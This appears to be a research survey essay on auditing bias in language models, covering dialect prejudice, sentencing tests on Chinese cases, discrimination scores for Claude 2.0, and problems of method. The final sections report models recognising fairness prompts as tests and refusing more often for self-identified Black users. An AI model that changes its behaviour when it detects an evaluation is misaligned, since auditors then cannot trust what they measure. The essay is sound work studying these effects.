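In human-feedback training, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers compared GPT-3, which hadn't had this training, with GPT-3.5, which had:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
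| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability of top overt adjectives (−2 to 2) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability of top covert adjectives (−2 to 2) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the overt changes were large and statistically significant, so feedback training widened the gap between overt and covert bias by reducing overt bias. Both versions of the paper say in their discussion that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't establish that the training increased it.

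The preprint said that such training teaches models to "conceal" their racism. The *Nature* version mostly says that the training obscures it. This wording is better because nothing in the experiment suggests that a model is trying to hide anything.

Hofmann and colleagues think that covert bias persists because nobody trains models to avoid it. Text from the web often mocks AAE. Developers know to filter out racial abuse, but the common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds possible reasons from later research. AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Reward models, the programs that score answers during feedback training, also often give text in the dialect lower scores.

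### Is it just a dislike of unusual English?

Departure from standard English doesn't seem to fully explain the models' bias against AAE. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words and letters in the SAE tweets, altering about a quarter of the words. The garbled tweets had a stereotype strength of 0.048, against 0.097 for AAE, even though the garbled text was much harder for the models to predict. A made-up error that isn't part of AAE, "he am going", had no effect.

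The researchers also checked whether the models were biased against dialects in general. In a test using short stories in three varieties of English, the score was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. The score for Indian English was indistinguishable from zero. In a similar test, "finna" scored about twice as high as "fixin to", a Southern expression with a similar meaning.

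Single features of AAE alone brought out the stereotypes. The researchers tested eight of them in minimal phrases, such as "she be drinking" against "she's usually drinking". All eight had a significant effect, from 0.111 for this use of "be" down to 0.013 for dropping the *s* in "she sings". These phrases contain no slurs or mistranslated tweets, so flaws in the tweet pairs can't fully explain the stereotypes.

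However, a general bias against non-standard English probably explains part of the effect. Garbled text had half the effect of AAE. The researchers attribute this to random errors that sometimes look like AAE, such as a missing "is". RoBERTa's score for Indian English was 0.046, close to its 0.053 for AAE.

The bigger limitation is that these checks covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and only adjectives. A bias against informal writing could in principle explain more of GPT-4's 14.5-point gap in convictions than it did of the older models' stereotypes.

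### Newer models and other dialects

Even the newest of the five models, GPT-4, is now several generations old. Later experiments mostly cover character, jobs and housing. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the conviction and death-penalty prompts on recent models, so the original percentages shouldn't be quoted as describing current chatbots.

The finding about feedback training has held up fairly well. Barnhart and colleagues ran a cleaner test than the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, because they did the training themselves and measured the same model before and after. They applied three kinds of preference training to Meta's small Llama 3 8B model and one kind to a Mistral model. The covert associations hardly changed. Training on feedback data translated into African American English (AAE) shifted them somewhat but didn't remove the bias.

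Their results match the rest of the original findings less closely. Llama 3 associated AAE with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and SAE with neutral ones. When the prompts named a race, all the models they tested had unfavourable associations with African Americans, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had only favourable ones. So favourable overt associations aren't a general property of language models, and may depend on how much safety training a company does.

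Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on the same 2,019 translated pairs. Each model rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally rated the SAE version higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. Most of these differences were small to moderate. The difference was smallest for determination and among the largest for how articulate the tweet was, which is partly a judgment about language.

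When the models saw both tweets together, the gaps mostly grew. DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average. Courts often have to decide between two people's accounts, so a test that shows a model one defendant at a time could miss much of the bias that appears when the model compares a defendant with a complainant who speaks differently.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the tweets as AAE or SAE often made the bias worse, especially in side-by-side comparisons, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet that the model was also given. A model could easily describe Black people favourably and still rate a tweet lower when it is labelled as AAE.

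They then tried to fix the problem by training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the SAE version. This reduced the gap on some traits and increased it on others, and it was less reliable when the model compared tweets side by side. Telling a model to be fair sometimes worked better, but results varied with the wording and from run to run.

Models show similar bias against speakers of other dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested seven German dialects and found significant bias against speakers of all seven on every trait except friendliness. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked models for housing-related judgments and found bias against both AAE and Nigerian Pidgin. The bias was strongest against Pidgin, although the effects were only modestly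 larger than their baseline for chance. These results make it harder to treat the prejudice as unique to AAE. Models seem to mark down a broad range of low-prestige speech, and racial stereotypes may add to that bias.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the widest test of newer models, covering 19 from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that Törnberg had written in both dialects with the same content. For AAE, the share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower on whether the tone was professional, 31 points lower on whether the person was hireable and 18 points lower on whether the person was intelligent. Every model answered "yes" less often for AAE on the first two questions. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and still showed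 this bias, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove it, but Törnberg didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning.

The question about tone is weak evidence of prejudice, because a model could regard any informal writing as unprofessional. The hiring question is stronger evidence, especially compared with another of Törnberg's experiments, which used first names instead of dialect. In that experiment, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that training has overcorrected the kind of discrimination that is easiest to audit but has not changed the dialect penalty. This resembles the old gap between overt and covert bias, although a name, like a dialect, is only an indirect sign of race.

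The closest question to a criminal verdict that Törnberg asked was about imprisonment. Llama 4 Maverick never answered "yes" for the SAE introductions, but did so 22% of the time for the same introductions in AAE. That difference is striking, but Törnberg singles out Llama 4 Maverick as an extreme case, and the test used only 15 pairs of introductions. The question also asks what a person's life has probably been like, so a model could associate AAE with prison without being more likely to convict.

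## Testing decisions by changing one legally irrelevant fact

Experiments with dialect test what a model infers from the way a person speaks. Experimenters can also use pairs of cases that differ only in a stated characteristic, such as the person's age or sex. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this in 2023 for decisions ranging from parole to mortgages. Hu and colleagues later did it on a much larger scale for sentencing in Chinese criminal cases.

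### Seventy questions for Claude 2.0

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model that Anthropic has since replaced many times. The researchers had a language model suggest decisions that an organisation might hand over to AI and write a short scenario for each. They read all 96 scenarios and kept 70, which covered decisions about parole, work visas, organ transplants, public housing, loans, job offers and whether to go on a date. The person in each scenario would always want the answer to be "yes".

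Each scenario had blanks for the person's age, race and gender. The researchers used nine ages from 20 to 100, five racial groups and three genders (male, female and non-binary), which makes 135 versions of each question and 9,450 in all. A typical scenario included reasons on both sides. One job applicant had glowing references but little experience, and would need a lot of training.

Claude had to answer yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They also paid people to rate a sample of the questions for quality, and the average rating was 4.76 out of 5. The raters checked whether the questions were sensible and well written, not whether they resembled what a parole board would type.

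### The discrimination score

The odds of a "yes" are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Tamkin and colleagues took the logarithm of these odds and compared each group with a white man aged 60. If *p* is the probability for someone in the group and *p*₀ the probability for the white man, the discrimination score is

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

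averaged over the questions. A score of zero means no difference, a positive score means that Claude favoured the group, and a negative score means the opposite.

Suppose the white man has a 50% chance of a "yes". His odds are 1, so his log-odds are 0. A score of +1.0 means the other person's log-odds are 1, so their odds are *e*, or about 2.72. Their probability is 2.72 divided by 3.72, which is 73%. The same score would raise a probability of 10% to 23%, and a probability of 90% to 96%.

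Percentage points would be easier to read, but they make bias hard to see on questions where nearly everyone gets a "yes". If the white man's chance is 95%, nobody can beat it by more than five points, however strongly the model favours them. Log-odds have no such ceiling. But a large score may not mean different decisions, since people with chances of 90% and 96% would both nearly always get their visa.

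The researchers estimated the scores with a regression that allowed the effects of race, gender and age to differ from question to question. Simply subtracting the averages gave very similar results. They didn't test combinations of these traits, so if Claude had strongly favoured Black women and slightly disfavoured Black men, the regression would have combined the two into one positive score for Black people.

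### Whom Claude 2.0 favoured

Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American people over white people. It was less likely to say "yes" to people over 60 than to younger people. The pattern was similar across most of the 70 questions, but only one was about parole, so the averages are little evidence of how Claude would have treated prisoners.

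A positive score is still a problem for a court. A parole board that frees a woman and refuses an otherwise identical man treats him unjustly, even if women have historically been disadvantaged. Tamkin and colleagues leave open how far developers should correct such preferences because people disagree about affirmative action, but that disagreement makes more sense for scholarships than for prison sentences.

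The result for age is harder to interpret than the result for race, because age is relevant to some of the questions. One is about enlistment, and an army has good reasons to turn down a 90-year-old. A lender might also consider age before approving a long mortgage. Some of the negative score for older people may therefore reflect sensible answers.

When the researchers replaced the stated race and gender with a name such as Jalen Washington, Claude's preferences became much weaker, though they remained statistically significant for every group except Black people. The penalty for age also remained, but those prompts still gave the age as a number. Real files often only hint at such characteristics, so the larger scores from stating them outright probably overstate the effect in practice. A hint can also shift decisions in a different direction from an explicit label, as the experiments with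 dialect showed.

Rewriting the scenarios in other styles didn't reverse any of these preferences. Emotional language, such as "I really just want to make the right call here", made them stronger, and a formal list of facts made them weaker. A distressed person who consults a model could therefore get a more biased answer than someone who pastes in a dry summary.

### Asking the model not to discriminate

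Tamkin and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the end of the prompt. In some prompts they told Claude that it was really important not to discriminate, with up to four "really"s. In others they told it that discrimination was illegal, or asked it to think aloud about how to avoid bias before answering.

Two of the most effective instructions reduced the average score to about 0.15, which turns a 50% chance into 54%. One stated that the law forbade considering protected characteristics. The other claimed that, because of a technical quirk, the user had to include the person's full profile, and asked Claude to decide as if those characteristics had been removed.

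A model can also avoid discrimination by giving everyone the same answer, so the researchers checked that Claude still distinguished between cases. With either instruction, the correlation between its new decisions and its original ones was about 0.92, so it wasn't giving everyone the same answer. But a correlation doesn't detect a shift that affects everyone equally. If an instruction had lowered every prisoner's chance of parole by 20 percentage points, the correlation would have been perfect.

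The questions also had no correct answers, so nobody could check whether the instructions made the decisions better or worse. The instructions worked for race and gender in Claude 2.0, but they may not work elsewhere. Similar instructions were less reliable at reducing the effects of evidence order and dialect in experiments by Bessis and colleagues and by Kondapally and colleagues.

A court could delete the characteristics from the file instead of asking a model to imagine they were missing. This works for a one-paragraph loan application, but it is harder in a long criminal file, where pronouns reveal the defendant's sex throughout and a witness's description may include race because the case depends on identification.

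### 177,100 versions of Chinese criminal cases

Hu and colleagues started from real judgments, so, unlike Tamkin and colleagues, they could compare a model's answers with the courts' decisions. Their dataset, JudiFair, contains 177,100 versions of cases from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments.

A team of legal experts chose 65 features that shouldn't affect a sentence and gave them 161 possible values in total. (Multiplying 161 by 1,100 gives the 177,100 versions.) Twenty-five of the features concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex, religion or savings, the victim's education and the season of the crime. The other 40 concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the prosecutor's religion, the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial online.

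To change a feature, the researchers replaced the sentence that stated it, or added one if the judgment didn't mention it. They prompted the model to act as a judge who knew Chinese law and to give the crime, whether the defendant was guilty, and the type of punishment and its length in months.

Some of the added details would look strange in a real case file, which doesn't normally state that the presiding judge is bisexual or has no savings. If an added detail contradicted the rest of the file, the prompt told the model to treat the added detail as true. This was necessary to make the change effective, but it also drew attention to facts that a reader would usually ignore. GLM 4, a Chinese model, gave sentences about 8% shorter when the judge was described as homosexual instead of heterosexual. The difference could come from a prejudice about judges or just from a reaction to an unusual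 detail.

### Inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy

Hu and colleagues measured inconsistency and bias, and added a third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy. To get a single inconsistency figure for each model, they averaged over the features. If *p* is the share of judgments in which changing feature *l* alters the output, and *w* is the number of judgments available for it, then

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\sum_l w_l\,p_l}{\sum_l w_l}$$

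Suppose that changing the defendant's sex alters the output in 15% of 1,000 judgments, and changing the defendant's job alters it in 30% of 500. The model's inconsistency on the two features together is 20%, because 300 of the 1,500 outputs change. A one-month change in the sentence counts as much as a ten-year change.

Imbalanced inaccuracy means the model's predictions are further from the real sentences for one group than for another. In Hu and colleagues' example, a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 months for women when the real sentence was 150 months for both. The model is biased against women, but it is wrong by 50 months in each case, so its inaccuracy is balanced.

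A model can also be less accurate for one sex without being biased. Suppose two men and two women were all sentenced to 150 months, and the model predicts 150 for both women but 100 for one man and 200 for the other. The average prediction is 150 months for both sexes, so there is no bias, but only the predictions for the men are wrong.

A lawyer who used this model for forecasts would give worse advice to male clients. But if a court used it to decide sentences, the men would have grounds for complaint only if 150 months was the right sentence, which is an assumption built into the measure.

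### Comparing each judgment with itself

Sentences for robbery and petty theft differ far more than two versions of the same robbery do. To keep the differences between crimes from swamping the effect of a feature, Hu and colleagues used a regression that gives each judgment its own baseline, known as a fixed effect. For a feature with two values, it is

$$\ln(\text{sentence}_{i}+1) = \gamma + \alpha x + \delta_i + \varepsilon$$

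Here *x* is 1 if the case has the changed value (such as a female defendant) and 0 if it has the reference value (a male defendant), *δᵢ* is the baseline for judgment *i*, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The researchers want to know *α*, the effect of the change.

The logarithm makes the effect proportional, so an extra month counts for more in a short sentence than in a long one. Adding one month to each sentence avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose a model sentences a thief to 10 months when described as a man and 9 when described as a woman, and a robber to 180 months as a man and 171 as a woman. After one month is added to each sentence, the logarithms fall by 0.095 for the thief and 0.051 for the robber. The average fall is 0.073, so *α* is −0.073, which means sentences are about 7% shorter for women.

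The main regression covers only prison terms of a fixed length. It leaves out life and death sentences, which have no number of months in JudiFair's answer format. If changing the defendant's sex led a model to give life instead of 15 years, this regression would miss that difference, which may be the most important kind.

### Ten false alarms per model

Testing many features also produces some significant results by chance. Each of the 65 features has one reference value, which leaves 96 other values to test. Hu and colleagues used a significance level of 0.1, so a value with no real effect had a one in ten chance of appearing significant. Even a perfectly unbiased model should therefore produce about 9.6 significant results, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of prejudice.

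So the researchers counted each model's significant results and calculated how likely an unbiased model would be to produce at least that many. For *k* results out of *N* tests at threshold *τ*, the probability is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{l=k}^{N}\binom{N}{l}\tau^{l}(1-\tau)^{N-l}$$

LFM 40B, a model from the American company Liquid AI, had 12 significant results. An unbiased model would have 12 or more by chance about a quarter of the time, so this isn't good evidence of bias. Microsoft's Phi 4 had 39, too many to plausibly be due to chance.

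The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but some aren't. GLM 4 Flash gave slightly shorter sentences when the prosecutor was Muslim, Buddhist or Christian than when the prosecutor was an atheist. That counts as three results, but all three comparisons use the same atheist version. If that version got slightly long sentences by chance, all three results would be false alarms. A high count is therefore more likely to occur by chance than the formula suggests. This could matter for a model with 15 significant results, but it is unlikely to account for Phi 4's 39.

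*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a free toolkit for the whole procedure. It runs the cases through a model and reports all three measures, and the user doesn't need to write code. A company that wants to sell software to courts could use the toolkit to test its product before anyone relies on it.

### What the models did

Hu and colleagues tested 16 models and reported inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy throughout. At a temperature of zero, inconsistency in 15 of the models ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17.3%. All of these models except LFM 40B had more statistically significant signs of bias than chance would explain, and 14 of the 15 showed imbalanced inaccuracy.

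The inconsistency figures probably include some randomness, because the measure doesn't subtract the variation between repeated runs of the same version. For example, raising the temperature to 1 increased the figure for Amazon's Nova Lite from 19% to 84%, mostly by making its answers more random rather than more sensitive to the judge's religion.

Features describing people produced more bias than features such as the time of the crime. Facts about the proceedings mattered slightly more than facts about the crime and those involved. For example, GLM 4, GLM 4 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B all gave sentences 6% or 7% longer when the judge had no savings instead of a million yuan. Few people would think to test the effect of the judge's savings, and this is an argument for testing long lists of features.

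A significant effect isn't necessarily a large one. When the defendant came from another province, GLM 4 added 1% to the sentence, or about 18 days on a five-year term. Other effects were big enough to matter a great deal to the person serving the sentence:

| Change to the defendant | GLM 4 | GLM 4 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini Flash 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman, not a man | 3% shorter | 6% longer | 11% longer | 11% longer |
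| From an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | 2% longer | 9% shorter | 10% shorter | 12% shorter |
| No savings, not a million yuan | 5% shorter | 11% shorter | No significant effect | 5% shorter |

An increase of 11% adds nearly seven months to a five-year sentence.

Hu and colleagues write that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, citing as an example that models generally treat women more leniently when the defendant's sex matters. Their detailed results don't support this example very well. GLM 4 was more lenient towards women, but three of the four models in the table were harsher towards them. Two models may both count as biased on sex but in opposite directions, so a court that replaced one with the other could reverse the injustice without reducing it.

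The level of the court and restrictions on the defendant's freedom before trial were among the features that most often affected sentences. GLM 4 gave sentences 5% longer when an intermediate court heard the case instead of a primary court, and 7% longer when a high court did. Pretrial restrictions had a similar effect on several models.

These effects make sense if the models are predicting what sentence a court would give. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, and the authorities are more likely to restrict someone they consider dangerous, so both facts suggest a longer sentence. But a judge who already has the facts of the crime shouldn't add months because a higher court is hearing the case. Although the prompt asked the models to judge, they may have partly predicted instead, since they learned from text about what courts do.

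None of the models predicted sentences accurately. Their predictions were off by 65 months on average. The average percentage error was 219%, equivalent to predicting 38 months for someone who received 12. Even the most accurate model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, was off by 46 months on average.

Neither newer nor larger models were less biased. But all 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, which is a short period in which to look for progress, and most were small or medium-sized and didn't reason before answering. These results are therefore weak evidence about today's best models.

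### Whether more accurate models are more biased

According to the abstract of the final paper, "more accurate predictions exacerbate biases". If this is right, a developer who trains a model to match past judgments more closely should expect it to become less fair, and a court that chooses the model that predicts best may get a more biased one.

Unfairness in real sentencing may explain this. Hu and colleagues took their cases from a dataset introduced in *LEEC for Judicial Fairness*, which also presented evidence that Chinese sentencing is unfair. A model that learns to imitate those courts would have to learn their unfairness too.

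The statistical evidence is weaker than the abstract implies. Across the 15 models at a temperature of zero, the correlation between a model's average error in months and its number of significant signs of bias is −0.70, so models with smaller errors did tend to show more bias. But this depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had by far the largest errors and the fewest signs of bias. Without it, the correlation is −0.42, which could easily be chance with only 14 models. Also removing Phi 4, which had the most signs of bias and the second-smallest errors, weakens the correlation to −0.18.

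The results for LFM 40B suggest another explanation. Its output changed in 59% of cases, so its answers were very noisy. Noise makes predictions less accurate and any steady difference between men and women harder to detect. A noisy model will therefore look both inaccurate and unbiased, even if it has the same underlying bias as the others. Hu and colleagues offer this explanation for their finding that more inconsistent models showed less bias, and it could also account for part of the link with accuracy.

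GLM 4 and Gemini Flash 1.5 differ in their bias about women, which is hard to explain if both models copied their biases from the courts. Biases about sexual orientation can't have come directly from Chinese judgments, which don't normally mention it. The models could have learned those biases from other text.

Comparing 15 models from different companies can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of other differences between the models. A better test would train one model on more and more past judgments and measure its accuracy and bias after each stage. The idea that accuracy brings bias is plausible and has some support so far, but developers shouldn't assume it always holds.

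### Other cases and other courts

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, a 2026 survey, praises JudiFair as the first large test of its kind but notes that it covers only Chinese law. Many of the features it tests, such as household registration and Communist Party membership, matter in China but wouldn't transfer well to other countries. An American researcher, for example, would want to test race.

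Dai and Lin also used Chinese cases in *JUDICIOUS*. They changed sensitive characteristics in 55 real cases covering 11 charges, and found that these characteristics influenced models to varying degrees. This fits Hu and colleagues' results, although 55 cases are too few to measure small effects.

In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues gave models labour disputes along with social media opinion about them, which is not part of the case, and compared the results with 10,000 real judgments. Public opinion made the compensation unstable and often higher than the real awards. This kind of influence is easier to exploit than a prejudice about age or sex, because an employee can start a campaign online and a model that searches the web may find it.

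It is sometimes unclear whether a fact is legally irrelevant. *LLMs AS SIMULATED JURORS* lists influences on human verdicts in sexual assault trials, including the defendant's race, the social status of the people involved, the number of allegations and any delay in reporting. Race should clearly make no difference, but several independent allegations can be evidence in some legal systems, so a model that convicts more often when there are more accusers isn't necessarily biased.

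The closest American comparison, *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), describes a different kind of model. It is a transformer, the type of network that language models use, but it was trained on records of past court cases to predict what happens at each stage, such as whether a court releases a defendant without bail. The researchers altered one fact about a defendant, kept the rest the same and recorded how the predicted probabilities changed.

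The model predicted that defendants with many earlier cases were less likely to be released without bail, and that younger defendants were more likely to have to wear an ankle monitor. Changing the defendant's race moved the predicted probabilities by only 0.09 percentage points on average. However, the model predicted that Black defendants were slightly more likely to have a public defender, and that courts were slightly more likely to find probable cause (enough evidence for the case to go ahead) against them.

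These figures aren't on the same scale as the effects in JudiFair, though they look much better than most of them. They measure the probabilities of many possible events, most of which may have little to do with race, while JudiFair's effects measure changes in the length of sentences. An average of 0.0009 could also hide a larger effect on one important decision, such as bail.

Changing only the defendant's race also leaves their record of earlier cases unchanged. If police stop Black people more often, a Black defendant may have a longer record than a white defendant who behaved the same way, and the model will predict a harsher outcome because of the record. Swapping "Black" for "white" won't reveal this. The tiny effect of race therefore doesn't show that the courts in the data treated Black and white people equally, or that a tool trained on their decisions would.

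## What a hypothetical verdict can show about a model's bias

Suppose a model regularly gives invented thieves longer sentences when they are men than when they are women. To conclude that the model has a bias that matters outside the experiment, a researcher needs an argument with five steps:

1. The two versions of each case differ only in a legally irrelevant feature.
2. The decisions shift in one direction when that feature changes.
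3. So the feature causes the shift.
4. The cause lies in the model and not in one way of wording the prompt.
5. It would also affect the tasks people really use the model for.

Someone might agree that the thief's sex changed the sentences in the experiment but doubt that it would do so with another prompt or in a 300-page court file. The doubt about the court file concerns external validity, the degree to which a test result holds in real use.

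### Why researchers ask for verdicts

Court decisions make a good test of bias partly because, under the law, some traits, such as a defendant's race, must not affect the verdict. A researcher who finds that race changes a model's verdicts therefore doesn't need to argue about whether this is a fault. Other decisions are less clear. For example, Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude whether to go on a date with someone, and it would be odd to insist that the person's age should not affect the answer.

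A model asked for a verdict also has to choose, as a court does. This can reveal leanings that an open question doesn't, because a model that must pick "convicted" or "acquitted" can't answer with a general statement about equality. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and other models largely refused to agree with stereotypes but still showed bias when tested indirectly.

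Forcing a model to choose a verdict can exaggerate its bias. Suppose a model gives "convicted" a probability of 0.52 for every man and 0.48 for every woman. A researcher who records only the likelier word will report that the model convicts all the men and none of the women. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six models used for people with various physical features, and found that counting the models' choices often made bias look larger than their probabilities did. The count is still informative because real courts also turn small leanings into whole verdicts, but researchers should report the probabilities too.

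Perhaps the biggest advantage is that a model will answer the same case any number of times. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue, about algorithms in general, that discrimination by people is hard to prove because their reasons are hidden, sometimes even from themselves. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one detail about a person and run the algorithm again. They add that this works only if the law makes organisations keep the necessary records and open them to inspection.

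The practical difference is large. A judge who had just sentenced the male thief would recognise the female thief's case, so each judge can see only one version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* months between the versions, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

judges per version, where *σ* is the standard deviation of their sentences. If *σ* is 10 months and the researcher wants to detect a difference of one month, that is 1,568 judges for the man and as many again for the woman. Few countries could supply them, but a model could produce the same number of sentences in an afternoon.

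Those 3,136 sentences would all concern the theft of one bicycle. Repetition measures the model's behaviour on that case very precisely but reveals little about other thefts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of how models treat invented patients, recommends using the case, not the individual answer, as the unit of analysis for this kind of test. Counted this way, part of that audit had a sample of only six cases, however many times the models answered them.

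### Whether only one thing changed

Researchers testing for bias can easily change two things by accident when they mean to change one. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated higher salaries for the men, by about 1% to 3% on average. But the versions also described the candidates differently, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, so the wording may have contributed to the gap.

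The researchers then gave both versions the same descriptions in a smaller test with four models. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four. When they acted as a senior expert, this happened in only one. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A researcher who skipped this check would have attributed the whole gap to the candidate's sex.

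Even a careful study can mistake a difference between cases for bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. When the researchers reworded the prompts for some of the job applications, Black applicants seemed to do worse by 0.32 points. This happened because the Black names in that subset had ended up on weaker applications, not because of the new wording. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications.

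Names are an imperfect way to signal race, because they also suggest a person's age, class or education. In the pain-management audit, the one apparent pattern in the six-case test seemed to come from a single name. An experiment with only one "Black" name and one "white" name couldn't have distinguished an effect of race from an effect of that particular name.

Dialect carries even more information. A tweet in African American English may suggest that the writer is young, comes from a particular place or is writing to friends, so a critic could say that the models in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment reacted to one of those things instead of race. Their tests with garbled text and other dialects answer part of this objection. Regardless of those tests, being young or writing informally isn't evidence of guilt either, so a model that convicts people more often because of their grammar is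 making a mistake, whatever it inferred from the grammar.

This reply works best for the translated pairs, where both statements have the same content. In other pairs, one speaker might describe a fight and the other breakfast, and that difference might be relevant to a real charge.

### From a difference to a cause

If the versions of a case differ in only one feature and chance can't explain the shift in verdicts, that feature is the most likely cause. The reasoning is the same as in a medical trial, with the advantage that the same "patient" gets both treatments. The researcher still needs to balance everything else about the prompt, including the order in which people appear.

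Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in various situations. When being chosen was desirable, as with a promotion or a loan, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. They also picked whoever came first 57.2% of the time. These two preferences would have been indistinguishable if the woman had always come first, but Rozado presented every pair of documents twice, with the male and female labels swapped.

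Researchers who can see inside a model can test the cause more directly. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring decisions. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, then subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction that roughly represents race inside the model. While the model screened job applicants, they changed every activation **v** to

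$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is the direction, with a length of 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. This puts every applicant at the same point along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. They did the same for sex.

If race was causing the gap, this change should shrink it, and it did. In the open models the researchers tested, gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The change also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers hadn't used colleges to find the direction.

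This is stronger evidence than a difference in outputs, because it links the decisions to something inside the model. But the direction may also capture things that correlate with race in the text, such as class. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Nobody seems to have tried it on verdicts.

### Whether the cause is the model or the wording

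A prompt's wording can greatly change the result of a bias test. Gao and Kreiss rewrote their prompts to mention gender or look more like test questions. On average, this moved roughly half of the probability from one pronoun to another, typically away from "he" and towards "they". Their small edits to prompts from earlier studies often changed or even reversed the measured bias.

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently for bias. A critic might conclude that a model has no bias of its own, only results on particular prompts.

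I think this goes too far.

A model that penalises a group under some wordings of a prompt is biased under those wordings. Similarly, a judge who is harsh on men only before lunch is still biased, and the men who come to court then have a real complaint. This sensitivity to wording limits how far a researcher can generalise, and testing more wordings allows them to generalise further.

Some results hold when the prompt's wording changes. Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts for each of their experiments, and rewriting Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios in other styles didn't reverse Claude 2.0's preferences. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions made no measurable difference once they had fixed the mix of applications.

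### Refusals and recognised tests

Models sometimes refuse to answer, which can make their verdicts look biased when they aren't. Suppose a model is given 100 cases without the defendant's race, and it convicts in the 50 with strong evidence and acquits in the 50 with weak evidence. When the prompt states that the defendant is Black, the model refuses to answer 40 of the weak cases. It convicts in 50 of the 60 cases it answers, so its conviction rate rises from 50% to 83%, even though its verdict in each of those 60 cases is the same as before.

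The danger is realistic because refusals can depend on how the prompt conveys identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, two models refused requests more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the user wrote in dialect. Those requests did not concern verdicts, and the identity was the user's, not a defendant's. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately and compare verdicts only for pairs in which the model answered both versions. They can avoid refusals by reading the probabilities the model assigns to "convicted" and "acquitted", but this can reveal a leaning that an ordinary user would never encounter.

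Models may also detect that a prompt is a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names that suggested different races. The models ranked all four equally every time. When the researchers asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

The models also gave equal ranks when the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Otherwise identical applications deserve equal ranks, so these ties don't show whether the models had a hidden racial preference. The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality and spreading the names evenly across many prompts. Only 2% of responses then mentioned, unprompted, that it was a fairness test, and there was still no reliable racial gap.

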